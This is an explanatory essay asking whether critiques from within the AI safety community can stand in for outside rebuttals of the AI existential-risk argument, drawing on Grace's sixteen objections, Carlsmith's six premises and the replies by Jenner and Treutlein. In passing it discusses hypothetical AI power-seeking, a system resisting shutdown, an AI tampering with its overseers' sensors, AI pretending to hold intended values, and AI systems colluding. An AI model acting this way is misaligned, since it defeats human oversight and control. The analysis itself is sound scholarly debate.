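# Whether critiques from inside the AI safety community substitute for outside rebuttals

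## What counts as an inside critique and what counts as an outside rebuttal?

Since the early 2000s, a growing number of researchers have argued that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. These researchers, their funders, and the writers and forum regulars around them make up the AI safety community. Many of the most careful critics of the argument belong to that community. Their criticism may be enough for a reader, or the reader may also need to hear from people who think the argument fails.

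For example, the best-known list of holes in the argument is by Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. According to her website, *Katja Grace*, Time magazine has named her among the 100 most influential people in the field. Looking for weak points was already part of her job when Filan (2021) introduced her to podcast listeners in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Grace (2022) set out sixteen objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She still ended by calling the risk "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She may have found so many objections because she knew where to look, but someone who stays worried may also stop looking too soon.

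### The argument that the critics criticize

Opponents complain that they cannot find the argument in one place. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. In their rebuttal, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they found "no standard argument to respond to" and responded to a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Grace pieced together her version from reading and from "countless conversations in the AI risk community", which most outsiders have not had.

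Her outline has three steps. The first is that if people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given one will probably be goal-directed, acting to bring about some outcome. Such systems are worth money because an owner can supply the objective and let the system work out how to achieve it. Training may also produce them unintentionally. And according to coherence arguments, a system with somewhat inconsistent goals has reason to make them consistent, so it may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

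The next step is that the goals will probably be bad, "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Nobody knows how to give a machine human goals, and goals that merely resemble ours may conflict sharply with them. Part of the reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation. Bad goals can also be profitable for a while. A system built only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm everyone else. Even if people agreed on an acceptable goal, they have no reliable way to give it to a system that learns through training.

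Finally, AI systems with bad goals would take control of the future from humans. They might do it fast, through better technology and strategy or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by gathering more money and power than humans.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, cut the argument more finely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether such a catastrophe would happen by 2070, and used six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

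1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and model accurately what power over humans would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
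4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies them to get a probability for the whole chain. His total was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. This format makes the effect of an objection easy to see, since halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total.

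The two versions do not match premise for premise. Carlsmith tried not to rely on utility maximization, the idea of an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of value, but several of Grace's objections are aimed at that idea. Later summaries divide the argument differently again. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims, while Carlsmith's third premise combines them. Separating the claims lets a critic accept that a system will have the wrong goals but deny that it will try to seize power. An objection may therefore defeat one version without applying to another, and critics who do not say which version they mean will be told that nobody believes the one they are criticizing.

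### Four lines between insider and outsider

An insider is someone who takes this basic case for AI risk seriously and works, publishes or socializes in the community built around it. An outsider is someone whose career, training and social circle do not depend on that community. An inside critique is an insider's criticism of the basic case or of one of its steps. An outside rebuttal is an outsider's worked-out argument that the case, or one of its steps, fails. Being an insider is a matter of degree, because it depends on at least four things and people often have some without the others.

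The obvious difference between inside and outside critics is whether they believe the conclusion. A critic who already expects catastrophe has little reason to keep checking a step that seems to hold, and one who thinks the whole argument is nonsense may stop at the first flaw.

Career and funding can influence a person in the same direction as belief, since someone whose salary comes from a funder worried about AI has something to lose if the worry is mistaken. A critic who doesn't depend on that money can still have a stake in the answer. Barnett and colleagues open by reporting that their critics think their work "will destroy the world", and a company accused of this has an obvious commercial interest in the argument being wrong.

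Another criterion is social circle. Carlsmith thanks Grace in his report for discussing its opening picture of intelligence and power with him, so the six-premise statement of the case and the best-known list of objections to it grew partly out of the same conversations. The last criterion is technical vocabulary. A critic who knows what "instrumental convergence" means can address the actual argument, but may also have learned to see the problem the way the people who coined the term did.

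David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, has traits of both an insider and an outsider. He rejects influential arguments for existential risk from AI, but his CV lists a fellowship from July 2020 to August 2023 at an institute sympathetic to them, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good. In 2025 he told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he came to the subject because "it was mostly a job". Part of that job was to work on longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well should be an important moral priority. By his account, he began wanting to answer the more extreme AI worries around 2021, during the fellowship. He also has social ties to the community. He has a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a meeting place for the philanthropic movement that pays for much AI safety work, where he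 admits to "some degree of skepticism about effective altruism". His page on Manifund, a charitable funding site, shows a $2,000 donation for his critical blog.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the project that Grace co-founded, the George Mason University economist recalled entering the debate more than a decade earlier alongside his co-blogger Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders. Hanson knows the vocabulary and the people and has worked as an AI researcher, but he was still unconvinced. He thought that Yudkowsky and others overestimated the chance of a sudden, concentrated leap in AI power. He also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that now looks much less plausible.

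Geoffrey Hinton is close to the opposite case. He won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and built his career in universities and at Google, without any help from the AI safety community. Yet he accepts the conclusion that AI could wipe out humanity. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance, but added that nobody knows how to calculate one, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his version of the instrumental convergence argument, a warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

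Thorstad's papers are therefore outside rebuttals by someone with unusual inside access, and Hanson's objections nearly fit that description too. Keeping the four lines separate is useful because each leads to a different prediction about which critics will miss a flaw. If insiders miss a flaw because they believe the conclusion, Hinton is likely to miss it too. If the cause is their shared vocabulary, Hanson and Thorstad might also miss it, while a newcomer might see it at once.

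### Three jobs for criticism

Whether one kind of critic can replace another also depends on the purpose of the criticism. The most familiar purpose is finding flaws, and once a flaw is written down, it hardly matters who found it. Grace identified flaws but cautioned that a gap "is not necessarily unfillable" and that someone may have filled it in writings she had not read.

Two people can agree that nobody has shown how quickly AI would improve itself, yet disagree completely about how serious that flaw is. Grace remained concerned after considering her own sixteen objections, but a reader who had never worried about AI might take them as grounds to drop the subject. In Carlsmith's format, the dispute might be over whether an objection lowers a premise from 80% to 70%, which cuts the overall probability by an eighth, or to 8%, which cuts it by nine tenths.

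Criticism also shows third parties that an argument has survived a test. A legislator or student with no time to work through the objections wants to know whether people with a strong motive to refute the argument have tried, so the critic's identity matters even when the words are the same. Carlsmith hoped that his report would "facilitate productive debate", and the reviews that followed both found mistakes and showed third parties that the argument had been tested. In 2019, Hanson doubted that the visible debate was a good measure of how hard anyone had tested the arguments. He said that Yudkowsky and others "stopped engaging critics" once they had funding and recognition, and that people worried about AI rushed to answer a famous person's quip while longer, more thoughtful criticisms waited for a reply.

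One kind of criticism is a substitute for another if having the first leaves little to gain from the second. Two kinds are complements if each finds what the other misses. What there is to gain, or to miss, differs by job:

| Job | Inside critiques substitute for outside rebuttals if | The two are complements if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | outsiders' lists contain almost no real flaw that insiders' lists lack | each list contains real flaws that the other lacks |
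| Judging seriousness | outsiders who knew the same flaws would weigh them about equally well and add no correction | each group misjudges some flaws that the other weighs correctly |
| Showing that the argument has survived a test | a reader who has watched insiders try to break it learns little more from watching outsiders try | an outsider's attempt answers doubts about motive, and an insider's answers doubts about expertise |

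The rows need not agree. Insiders could find every flaw there is and still convince nobody else that they had really looked.

### Filtered evidence

Someone may also have selected what reaches the reader. The entry *filtered evidence* on LessWrong, the community's main discussion site, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports, or opposes, a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, hosted on the website Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and the probability rises to 8 in 9, or 89%. If the speaker reports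 every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to 1 in 17, or about 6%. The listener therefore cannot interpret the report without knowing how the speaker chose what to include.

Both insiders and outsiders filter their criticisms of the basic case in this way. An insider reports the objections that still seem open after years of talking to believers, and may leave out one that those believers consider settled. Thorstad, an outsider, told Haimes that he wrote against the singularity hypothesis, on which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours, even though he thought it was losing popularity. He chose it because it was the only one with enough support from established philosophers to merit a scholarly reply. That is a sensible rule for an academic, but it makes his choice weak evidence about the strength of the arguments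 he passed over.

Courts handle filtered evidence by hearing two sides with opposite motives, so that someone has a reason to present each piece of it. Yudkowsky thought this almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possibilities, and less reliable for questions with many sides. He also warned against using filtering as a reason to dismiss any argument one dislikes. A flaw that Grace found in the argument is still a flaw, whatever led her to it. Filtering affects what a reader should assume about the objections nobody reported, and it matters most to someone new to the argument who has heard only one side.

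## When can one group of critics stand in for another?

To find a flaw in an argument, a critic has to understand the argument and not share the mistaken assumption behind the flaw. Insiders tend to understand the argument better because they know what the terms mean, which versions people still defend, and how the defenders answer the usual objections. Outsiders are more likely to question something the whole community takes for granted. Either kind of critic can therefore miss a flaw the other would catch.

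Many potential critics don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. They may have been unconcerned because they had never met the argument for AI risk, or they may never have looked it up because its conclusion seemed silly to them. The experts also fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People rarely argue for these starting assumptions, which affect how they interpret everything else.

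### How much an outsider has to learn

A critic needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk the language of a field, which someone can acquire through conversation without ever doing the work (*Expertise Revisited I*, 2015). *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in peer review. A reviewer may never have run the kind of experiment a grant application proposes, but has to be able to argue about it with people who have.

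Collins picked up this ability among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins thought LIGO needed more basic research on noise before it built them. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could bring new noise, though he called such noise "technical" and not "fundamental". Collins challenged readers of his account to guess his question before he revealed it. He wrote that anyone who couldn't had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they thought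 they had followed the physics.

Similarly, a newcomer who has read one good summary of the basic case for AI risk might object that a machine has no survival instinct. Defenders will answer that it doesn't need one, because a system that is switched off can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. A critic with interactional expertise expects this answer and might start by asking why a trained system would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

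Outsiders can learn to do this, but it takes time. After nearly a decade of immersion, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, in which judges try to tell real members of a group from pretenders by their answers. Even then, the organizers banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious differences in style. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he disagreed with the physicists, and he now calls the attempt "futile". The basic case is probably easier to learn than gravitational-wave physics, since most of it is in ordinary prose on public websites, but a weekend's reading is unlikely to be enough.

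Collins had based his side of the argument with Barish on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the outsider's objection came from an insider. Collins and Evans also suspect that someone who speaks a field's language but doesn't do its work would lose the language, or begin to distort it, without regular contact with the people who do. If so, an outside critic of AI risk who wants to stay competent has to keep talking to insiders, and may come to depend on them for friends and invitations as well as information.

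### Assumptions that nobody examines

The philosopher Helen Longino gives the best-developed reason to want outside critics. She argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Suppose researchers find a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones regulate such processes and are not just a by-product of them. Researchers seldom state these assumptions, and other people expose them through criticism.

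When members of a community criticize each other well, they catch the assumptions peculiar to individuals but miss the ones everybody holds. Longino thinks that open criticism may even strengthen these shared assumptions, because they persist in a community that does seem to test its beliefs. She therefore distinguishes two senses of justification. A claim has narrow justification if it survives scrutiny from every perspective within the community, and broad justification if it also survives scrutiny from every perspective outside.

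The two camps in the survey show how this could happen with AI. Suppose that a system in a test ignores an instruction to stop. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool reads the log and sees a defect to repair, while a researcher who thinks of AI as an agent reads the same log and sees an early sign of self-preservation. A group whose members all share one of these views, whichever view it is, will be slow to ask what justifies their interpretation.

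But an outsider who exposes an assumption has not refuted it. On Longino's account, a community has to drop an assumption only if it conflicts with data, values or other assumptions that the community accepts. If critics show only that the assumption is optional or poorly supported, members should admit that they could have assumed something else, and be less confident. In Carlsmith's six-premise version of the case, the objection "you are only assuming that capable systems will have goals" is a reason to lower the probability of a premise, perhaps by a lot, but not to set it to zero.

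Outside criticism also does no good if nobody responds to it. Longino's earlier essay, *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions under which criticism can turn private opinion into knowledge. The community needs recognized forums for criticism, its beliefs must change over time in response, it must have public standards for judging criticism, and it must treat its members and critics as intellectual equals. She adds that equality does not give everyone the same authority on every subject, whatever their training. Hanson's complaint that leading figures had stopped engaging their critics concerns the second condition. The first is easier to satisfy, since anyone can post an objection on a forum.

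People also check an argument less carefully when they wrote it themselves. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the problems again, along with their earlier answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented participants' own answer and argument as someone else's, and told them they had given a different answer.

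About half of the participants (53%) later said they had noticed. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They were fairly good at telling which arguments to reject, turning down 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones. The results were similar in a second experiment with 174 people, where 58% rejected their own argument, including 69% of those who had argued for a wrong answer and 43% of those who had argued for a right one. In this experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer and then had to write an argument for it. Writing the argument did not make them much more critical of their answer. On the key problem, 141 kept their answer and 23 changed it, and they kept wrong answers about as often as right ones.

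Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggested that some participants may not have been paying attention, because those who noticed the swap had tended to do well on the problems. The researchers' figures from the first experiment fit this: 64% of people who had solved the key problem said they noticed the swap, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong.

The swap also changed two things at once, because participants believed both that a stranger had written the argument and that they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues point to older experiments in which people were lax about any argument whose conclusion they accepted, whoever wrote it. If agreement is what matters, an insider who reads a colleague's case for AI risk is not much better placed than the colleague to spot its flaws. An outsider who reads a fellow sceptic's rebuttal has the same problem. A group can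 also appoint a member to argue the other side, which experiments on dissent have compared with sincere disagreement.

Hostile readers make mistakes too. In the first experiment, 18 of the 60 rejected arguments supported the right answer, as did 16 of 50 in the second, so about three in ten rejections were errors, even on logic problems with a single correct solution. If outside critics of AI risk do no better, someone who knows the argument well will have to weed out their bad objections.

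### What one outsider adds to ten insiders

An example with invented numbers shows how much these advantages could matter. Suppose an argument can have two kinds of flaw, ordinary flaws and flaws that rest on a shared assumption. Each insider misses an ordinary flaw with probability 0.2 and a shared-assumption flaw with probability 0.9. Within each kind, insiders miss flaws independently of one another. An outsider misses a shared-assumption flaw with probability 0.4.

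| Who has checked the argument | Chance that everyone misses an ordinary flaw | Chance that everyone misses a shared-assumption flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ten insiders | about 1 in 10 million | 0.35 |
| Eleven insiders | about 1 in 50 million | 0.31 |
| Ten insiders and one outsider | at most 1 in 10 million | 0.14 |

Each entry is the product of the individual probabilities, so ten insiders all miss the second kind of flaw with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. Adding an eleventh insider lowers this only to 0.31, but adding the outsider instead lowers it to 0.14. It would take nine more insiders to match the outsider. The outsider isn't needed for ordinary flaws, because the first few insiders find nearly all of them, so insiders would be a good substitute if every flaw were ordinary.

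The outsider's 0.4 chance of missing the flaw depends on understanding as well as independence. Suppose this outsider has taken the time to learn the argument, and has a 75% chance of understanding it and, if they do, an 80% chance of noticing the flaw. That gives a 60% chance of finding it. An outsider who has only skimmed the argument might have a 20% chance of understanding it, which is roughly the share of surveyed experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. Their chance of finding the flaw is then 16%, and adding them to the ten insiders lowers the chance that everyone misses it only from 0.35 to 0.29, which is hardly better than adding another insider.

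If half of all flaws rest on the shared assumption, the average insider misses 55% of flaws, and ten insiders together overlook about 17%, nearly all of which rest on that assumption. A reader who knew only the 55% average and treated all misses as independent would badly overrate the group, calculating that the ten overlook about 0.25% of flaws.

Real insiders are probably less independent than the invented ones, because they talk to each other. Grace and Carlsmith, for example, probably amount to fewer than two independent checks. Ten outside philosophers from one department could also share an assumption, and the tenth would then add as little as the tenth insider.

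### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Nobody can look up these probabilities for the real argument. But when two groups each list the flaws they found, the overlap between the lists gives a clue to how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

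If the first list has n1 flaws, the second has n2, and m flaws appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

The second group has found a fraction m/n1 of the flaws on the first list. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it has found the same fraction of the total, so m/n1 = n2/N. Suppose insiders list 20 flaws and outsiders list 12, with 8 in common. The outsiders found 8 of the insiders' 20, or 40%, so their 12 flaws should be about 40% of the total, which puts the total at about 30. Together the groups know of 20 + 12 − 8 = 24 flaws, which leaves about 6 that neither group has found.

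The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both groups to find. Suppose the argument has 40 flaws, and ten of them rest on an assumption so widespread that neither group can see them. The lists would not change, so the formula would still give 30, but 16 flaws would be left to find instead of 6.

Flaws that are merely hard to see cause the same problem. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors checking documents that each contained 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate of the total was 29. With ten hard defects it fell to 21, and with twenty it fell to 13. In those last two cases the pair would typically have found about 20 and 12 defects, so they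 would have thought roughly one was left when about 10 or 18 remained. Both lists consist mostly of easy defects, so they overlap heavily, which makes it seem that the inspectors have found almost everything. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found the same bias in real inspections, where estimates tended to fall below the actual defect counts, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

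The error can also go the other way if the two groups are good at different things. In another invented example, an argument has 20 ordinary flaws and 20 that rest on an assumption insiders share. Insiders find 16 of the first kind and 2 of the second, while outsiders find 6 and 12, so each group lists 18 flaws. If the finds are otherwise unrelated, about 6 flaws will be on both lists, and the estimate will be 54, 14 too many. Complementary critics can be expected to have a small overlap, even though it makes the estimated total unreliable.

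Arguments are also hard to count. Two critics may describe one flaw so differently that it looks like two, or an outsider may have read Grace's sixteen objections first and repeated some of them, which would inflate the overlap. Mistaken objections can also distort the estimate. In the example with lists of 20 and 12, suppose the four flaws found only by outsiders are misunderstandings. The outsiders' list shrinks to 8, all of which the insiders also found, and the estimated total falls to 20, with none left to find. A reader who compares the real lists of insiders and outside academics should therefore look closely at the few items that appear on only one of them.

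### Programs that failed together

Keeping the two groups from speaking to each other might seem to avoid the shared difficulty that spoils these estimates, and software engineers once hoped the same of separate programming teams. They proposed having each team write its own version of the same program, running all the versions at once, and accepting the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, two would hardly ever fail on the same input.

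*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this idea. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same written requirements and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program they had good reason to trust.

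Six of the programs never failed, and all the others gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities didn't prevent this, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both. Experience didn't prevent it either, since the programmer most experienced in real-time systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

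Some of the mistakes came from a plausible but wrong idea. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a line, two of them can be on the same side of the third or on opposite sides. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing removes mistakes that only one person makes, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are common ones. The same could happen to an argument that a community has debated for twenty years. Members will have caught most of each other's individual slips, and the remaining flaws will tend to be those they all find hard to see.

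The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of the majority-vote method of making inaccurate statements about their work. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found a similar result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, when they gave the missile task to AI coding agents built on models from several companies. The 48 programs they accepted failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the requirements. Even so, a majority vote among three programs failed only 131 times, compared with an average of 387 for a single program.

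Choosing programmers who differ from each other helps, though less than one might hope. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Code from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. By analogy, an outside critic who has read many of the same books as the insiders may add more than another insider would, but less than a fully independent critic.

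Critics of AI risk all start from the same few statements of the case, much as the programmers started from the same requirements, and an ambiguous passage could mislead insiders and outsiders alike. But the comparison between programs and arguments is imperfect. Unlike the programmers, the critics read and talk to each other, so their mistakes may be even more alike. The factor of ten is also specific to one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to others.

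A majority vote goes wrong when most of the programs make the same mistake, but a single critic is enough to find a flaw. Never more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, so at least nineteen were always right. Knight and Leveson could tell which ones were right because they had a trusted program to compare them with. Readers of the AI risk debate have no such reference. When one outsider objects and ten insiders disagree, the outsider may have seen past a shared assumption or may have misunderstood the argument. Readers can only find out which by working through the objection themselves or trusting someone who has.

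## Which weaknesses have sympathizers listed in the case for AI risk?

Grace published her sixteen objections in August 2022. For nearly every one, she described what the world might look like if it turned out to matter, so readers can compare her list with what has happened since. She directed two objections at the first step of the basic case, that superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, four at the claim that their goals will be bad, nine at the claim that they could overpower humanity, and one at the whole argument.

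Seven weeks later, two AI safety researchers, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), replied to Katja Grace in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that other people had already filled most of the gaps, or that the gaps disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. If a gap disappears only when the argument changes, the objection to the old version was good, and someone now has to check the new one.

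### What "goal-directed" means

Grace's first complaint is that the meaning of "goal-directed" shifts during the argument. Companies may well want systems that pursue goals in some sense, but the argument depends on the systems being utility maximizers, which tend to seek control of everything. She imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people will compete for it.

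Other systems, from thermostats to people, push toward a goal without maximizing anything. Grace calls them pseudo-agents. She thinks a household robot could be built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for strange new ways to do so. Customers might prefer that. If maximizers are dangerous because nobody can specify a goal precisely enough, they will also cause their owners smaller problems, so the most profitable design probably falls well short of maximizing.

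She also doubted that a system that corrects its own inconsistencies must end up as a maximizer. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

Jenner and Treutlein argue for AI risk without relying on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, however it works internally. They accept that such a system could drive a car without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't has to find new ways to do it, and they think most of these will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect people to build such systems anyway, partly because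 competition makes easy objectives hard. For example, an AI might safely win an election by placing advertisements, but winning becomes harder once the other party has such an AI too.

The new definition fixes the ambiguity but changes the argument. The first step was originally about any given superhuman system, and it is now about systems that can do what nobody else can. The argument now depends on how often new ways to achieve a hard objective are dangerous. Jenner and Treutlein point out that existing AI systems routinely have unintended side effects, but a new way to reach a mathematical proof might require only thought.

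Grace's other objection to this step was that nobody had measured how strongly anything pushes AI systems toward goal-directedness, or how much of it would be enough for a disaster. They again answer a different question, about how hard it would be to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They suspect that any plan to stop them would itself be catastrophic by default, but admit that they are relying on "fuzzy intuitions".

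### How close an AI's values have to be to ours

People disagree about values, and might still disagree after thinking as long as they liked. Grace infers that putting an AI with values somewhere within the human range in charge of the future would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge. Anyone making the case for AI risk therefore has to show how close to human values an AI needs to be and how close training is likely to get, as well as that nobody can align AI perfectly.

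Grace was fairly hopeful that training could teach an AI human values. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because an AI that lacked only our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that a face is also ruined if it lacks a nose, yet programs that learn to draw faces from many photographs almost never leave it out.

Jenner and Treutlein agree that some differences are harmless, and they say which. Let U(s) be the value of an outcome s by human standards and U′(s) its value by the AI's, and suppose that the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. If people's favorite outcome is a, but the AI chooses b because it rates b at least as highly, then

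U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. The errors that worry Jenner and Treutlein break this condition. They expect an AI's objective to match ours in ordinary situations and to be very wrong in a few others. For example, an AI might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If training rewards whatever looks good to people, it will reward this as well.

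Some sympathizers also think the comparison with faces breaks down for superhuman systems. A program can learn to draw faces by imitating examples, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance for it to imitate. One obvious alternative is to have the program search for whatever a judge scores highest. But when a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result doesn't look like a face.

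In this reply, Jenner and Treutlein accept Grace's question and meet her objection by explaining how a difference that is small in most situations could still be disastrous. They don't establish how often training would produce such an error, or whether people would notice in time. Both sides also mostly left aside the worst case, in which a system pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Grace had said that her hopes depended on avoiding such systems, but she gave no argument that they are unlikely, so Jenner and Treutlein said little about how likely they are.

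The answer to Grace's point about short-term goals is weaker. Grace argues that an AI that cares only about the near future might have no reason to seize power, just as someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years are dangerous enough, because an AI that can take over the world could probably do it within a year. Their reply works only if the third step of the argument is true.

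### How much power intelligence brings

Introductions to AI risk often begin with the claim that humans dominate other animals because they are smarter. Grace thinks this gives individual intelligence too much credit. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge other people accumulated and to institutions, such as banks, that let strangers work together.

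If so, we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent weapons that beat everyone else's. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI at this level would do better to sell its work than to stockpile technology for itself, and its owners would probably keep the money. Grace also noted that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

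She didn't think this settled the matter. Her best guess was that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with each other, which could leave them in a stronger position than the usual argument implies. A footnote adds that in some fields only the hardest problem anyone can solve matters, so an AI slightly better than the best human is also ahead of all of society.

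Jenner and Treutlein answered these objections together, by replacing "somewhat more capable than the most capable human" with a prediction that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity. They conceded much of what Grace said about the first superhuman systems, but argued that it only delays the danger. A commenter on their reply pointed out that this delay might matter a great deal. People could use it to get better at controlling AI, and could set some AI systems to watch others. Even a very capable system might be unable to take over alone, just as no soldier can take over the world alone, although modern weapons make soldiers far more powerful than civilians. One of the pair conceded that their response "doesn't address this well", but still thought that AI systems would probably collude eventually, or that people might gradually lose control while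 still legally owning everything.

Grace's comparison with corporations challenges the whole argument. Corporations also pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. If the argument worked for AI, it seems it should also show that corporations will destroy us. There may be good reasons why they won't, but then anyone making the argument has to give those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

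Jenner and Treutlein supply the missing premise that Grace asked for. They say that a corporation can't keep growing more capable in the way that AI can, because it contains relatively few people, who want different things and are hard to coordinate. This is a good answer and strengthens the case for AI risk, but the case now relies even more on AI capabilities continuing to grow.

Her last objection to the third step is that words like "control", "power" and "alignment" are vague. For example, both sides may be able to have control at once. Grace guessed that the argument would still hold with more careful definitions, but she remembered worries about overpopulation, where a compelling abstract argument turned out not to fit the world very well. Jenner and Treutlein define goal-directedness more clearly, but not control.

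### Older doubts from people who stayed worried

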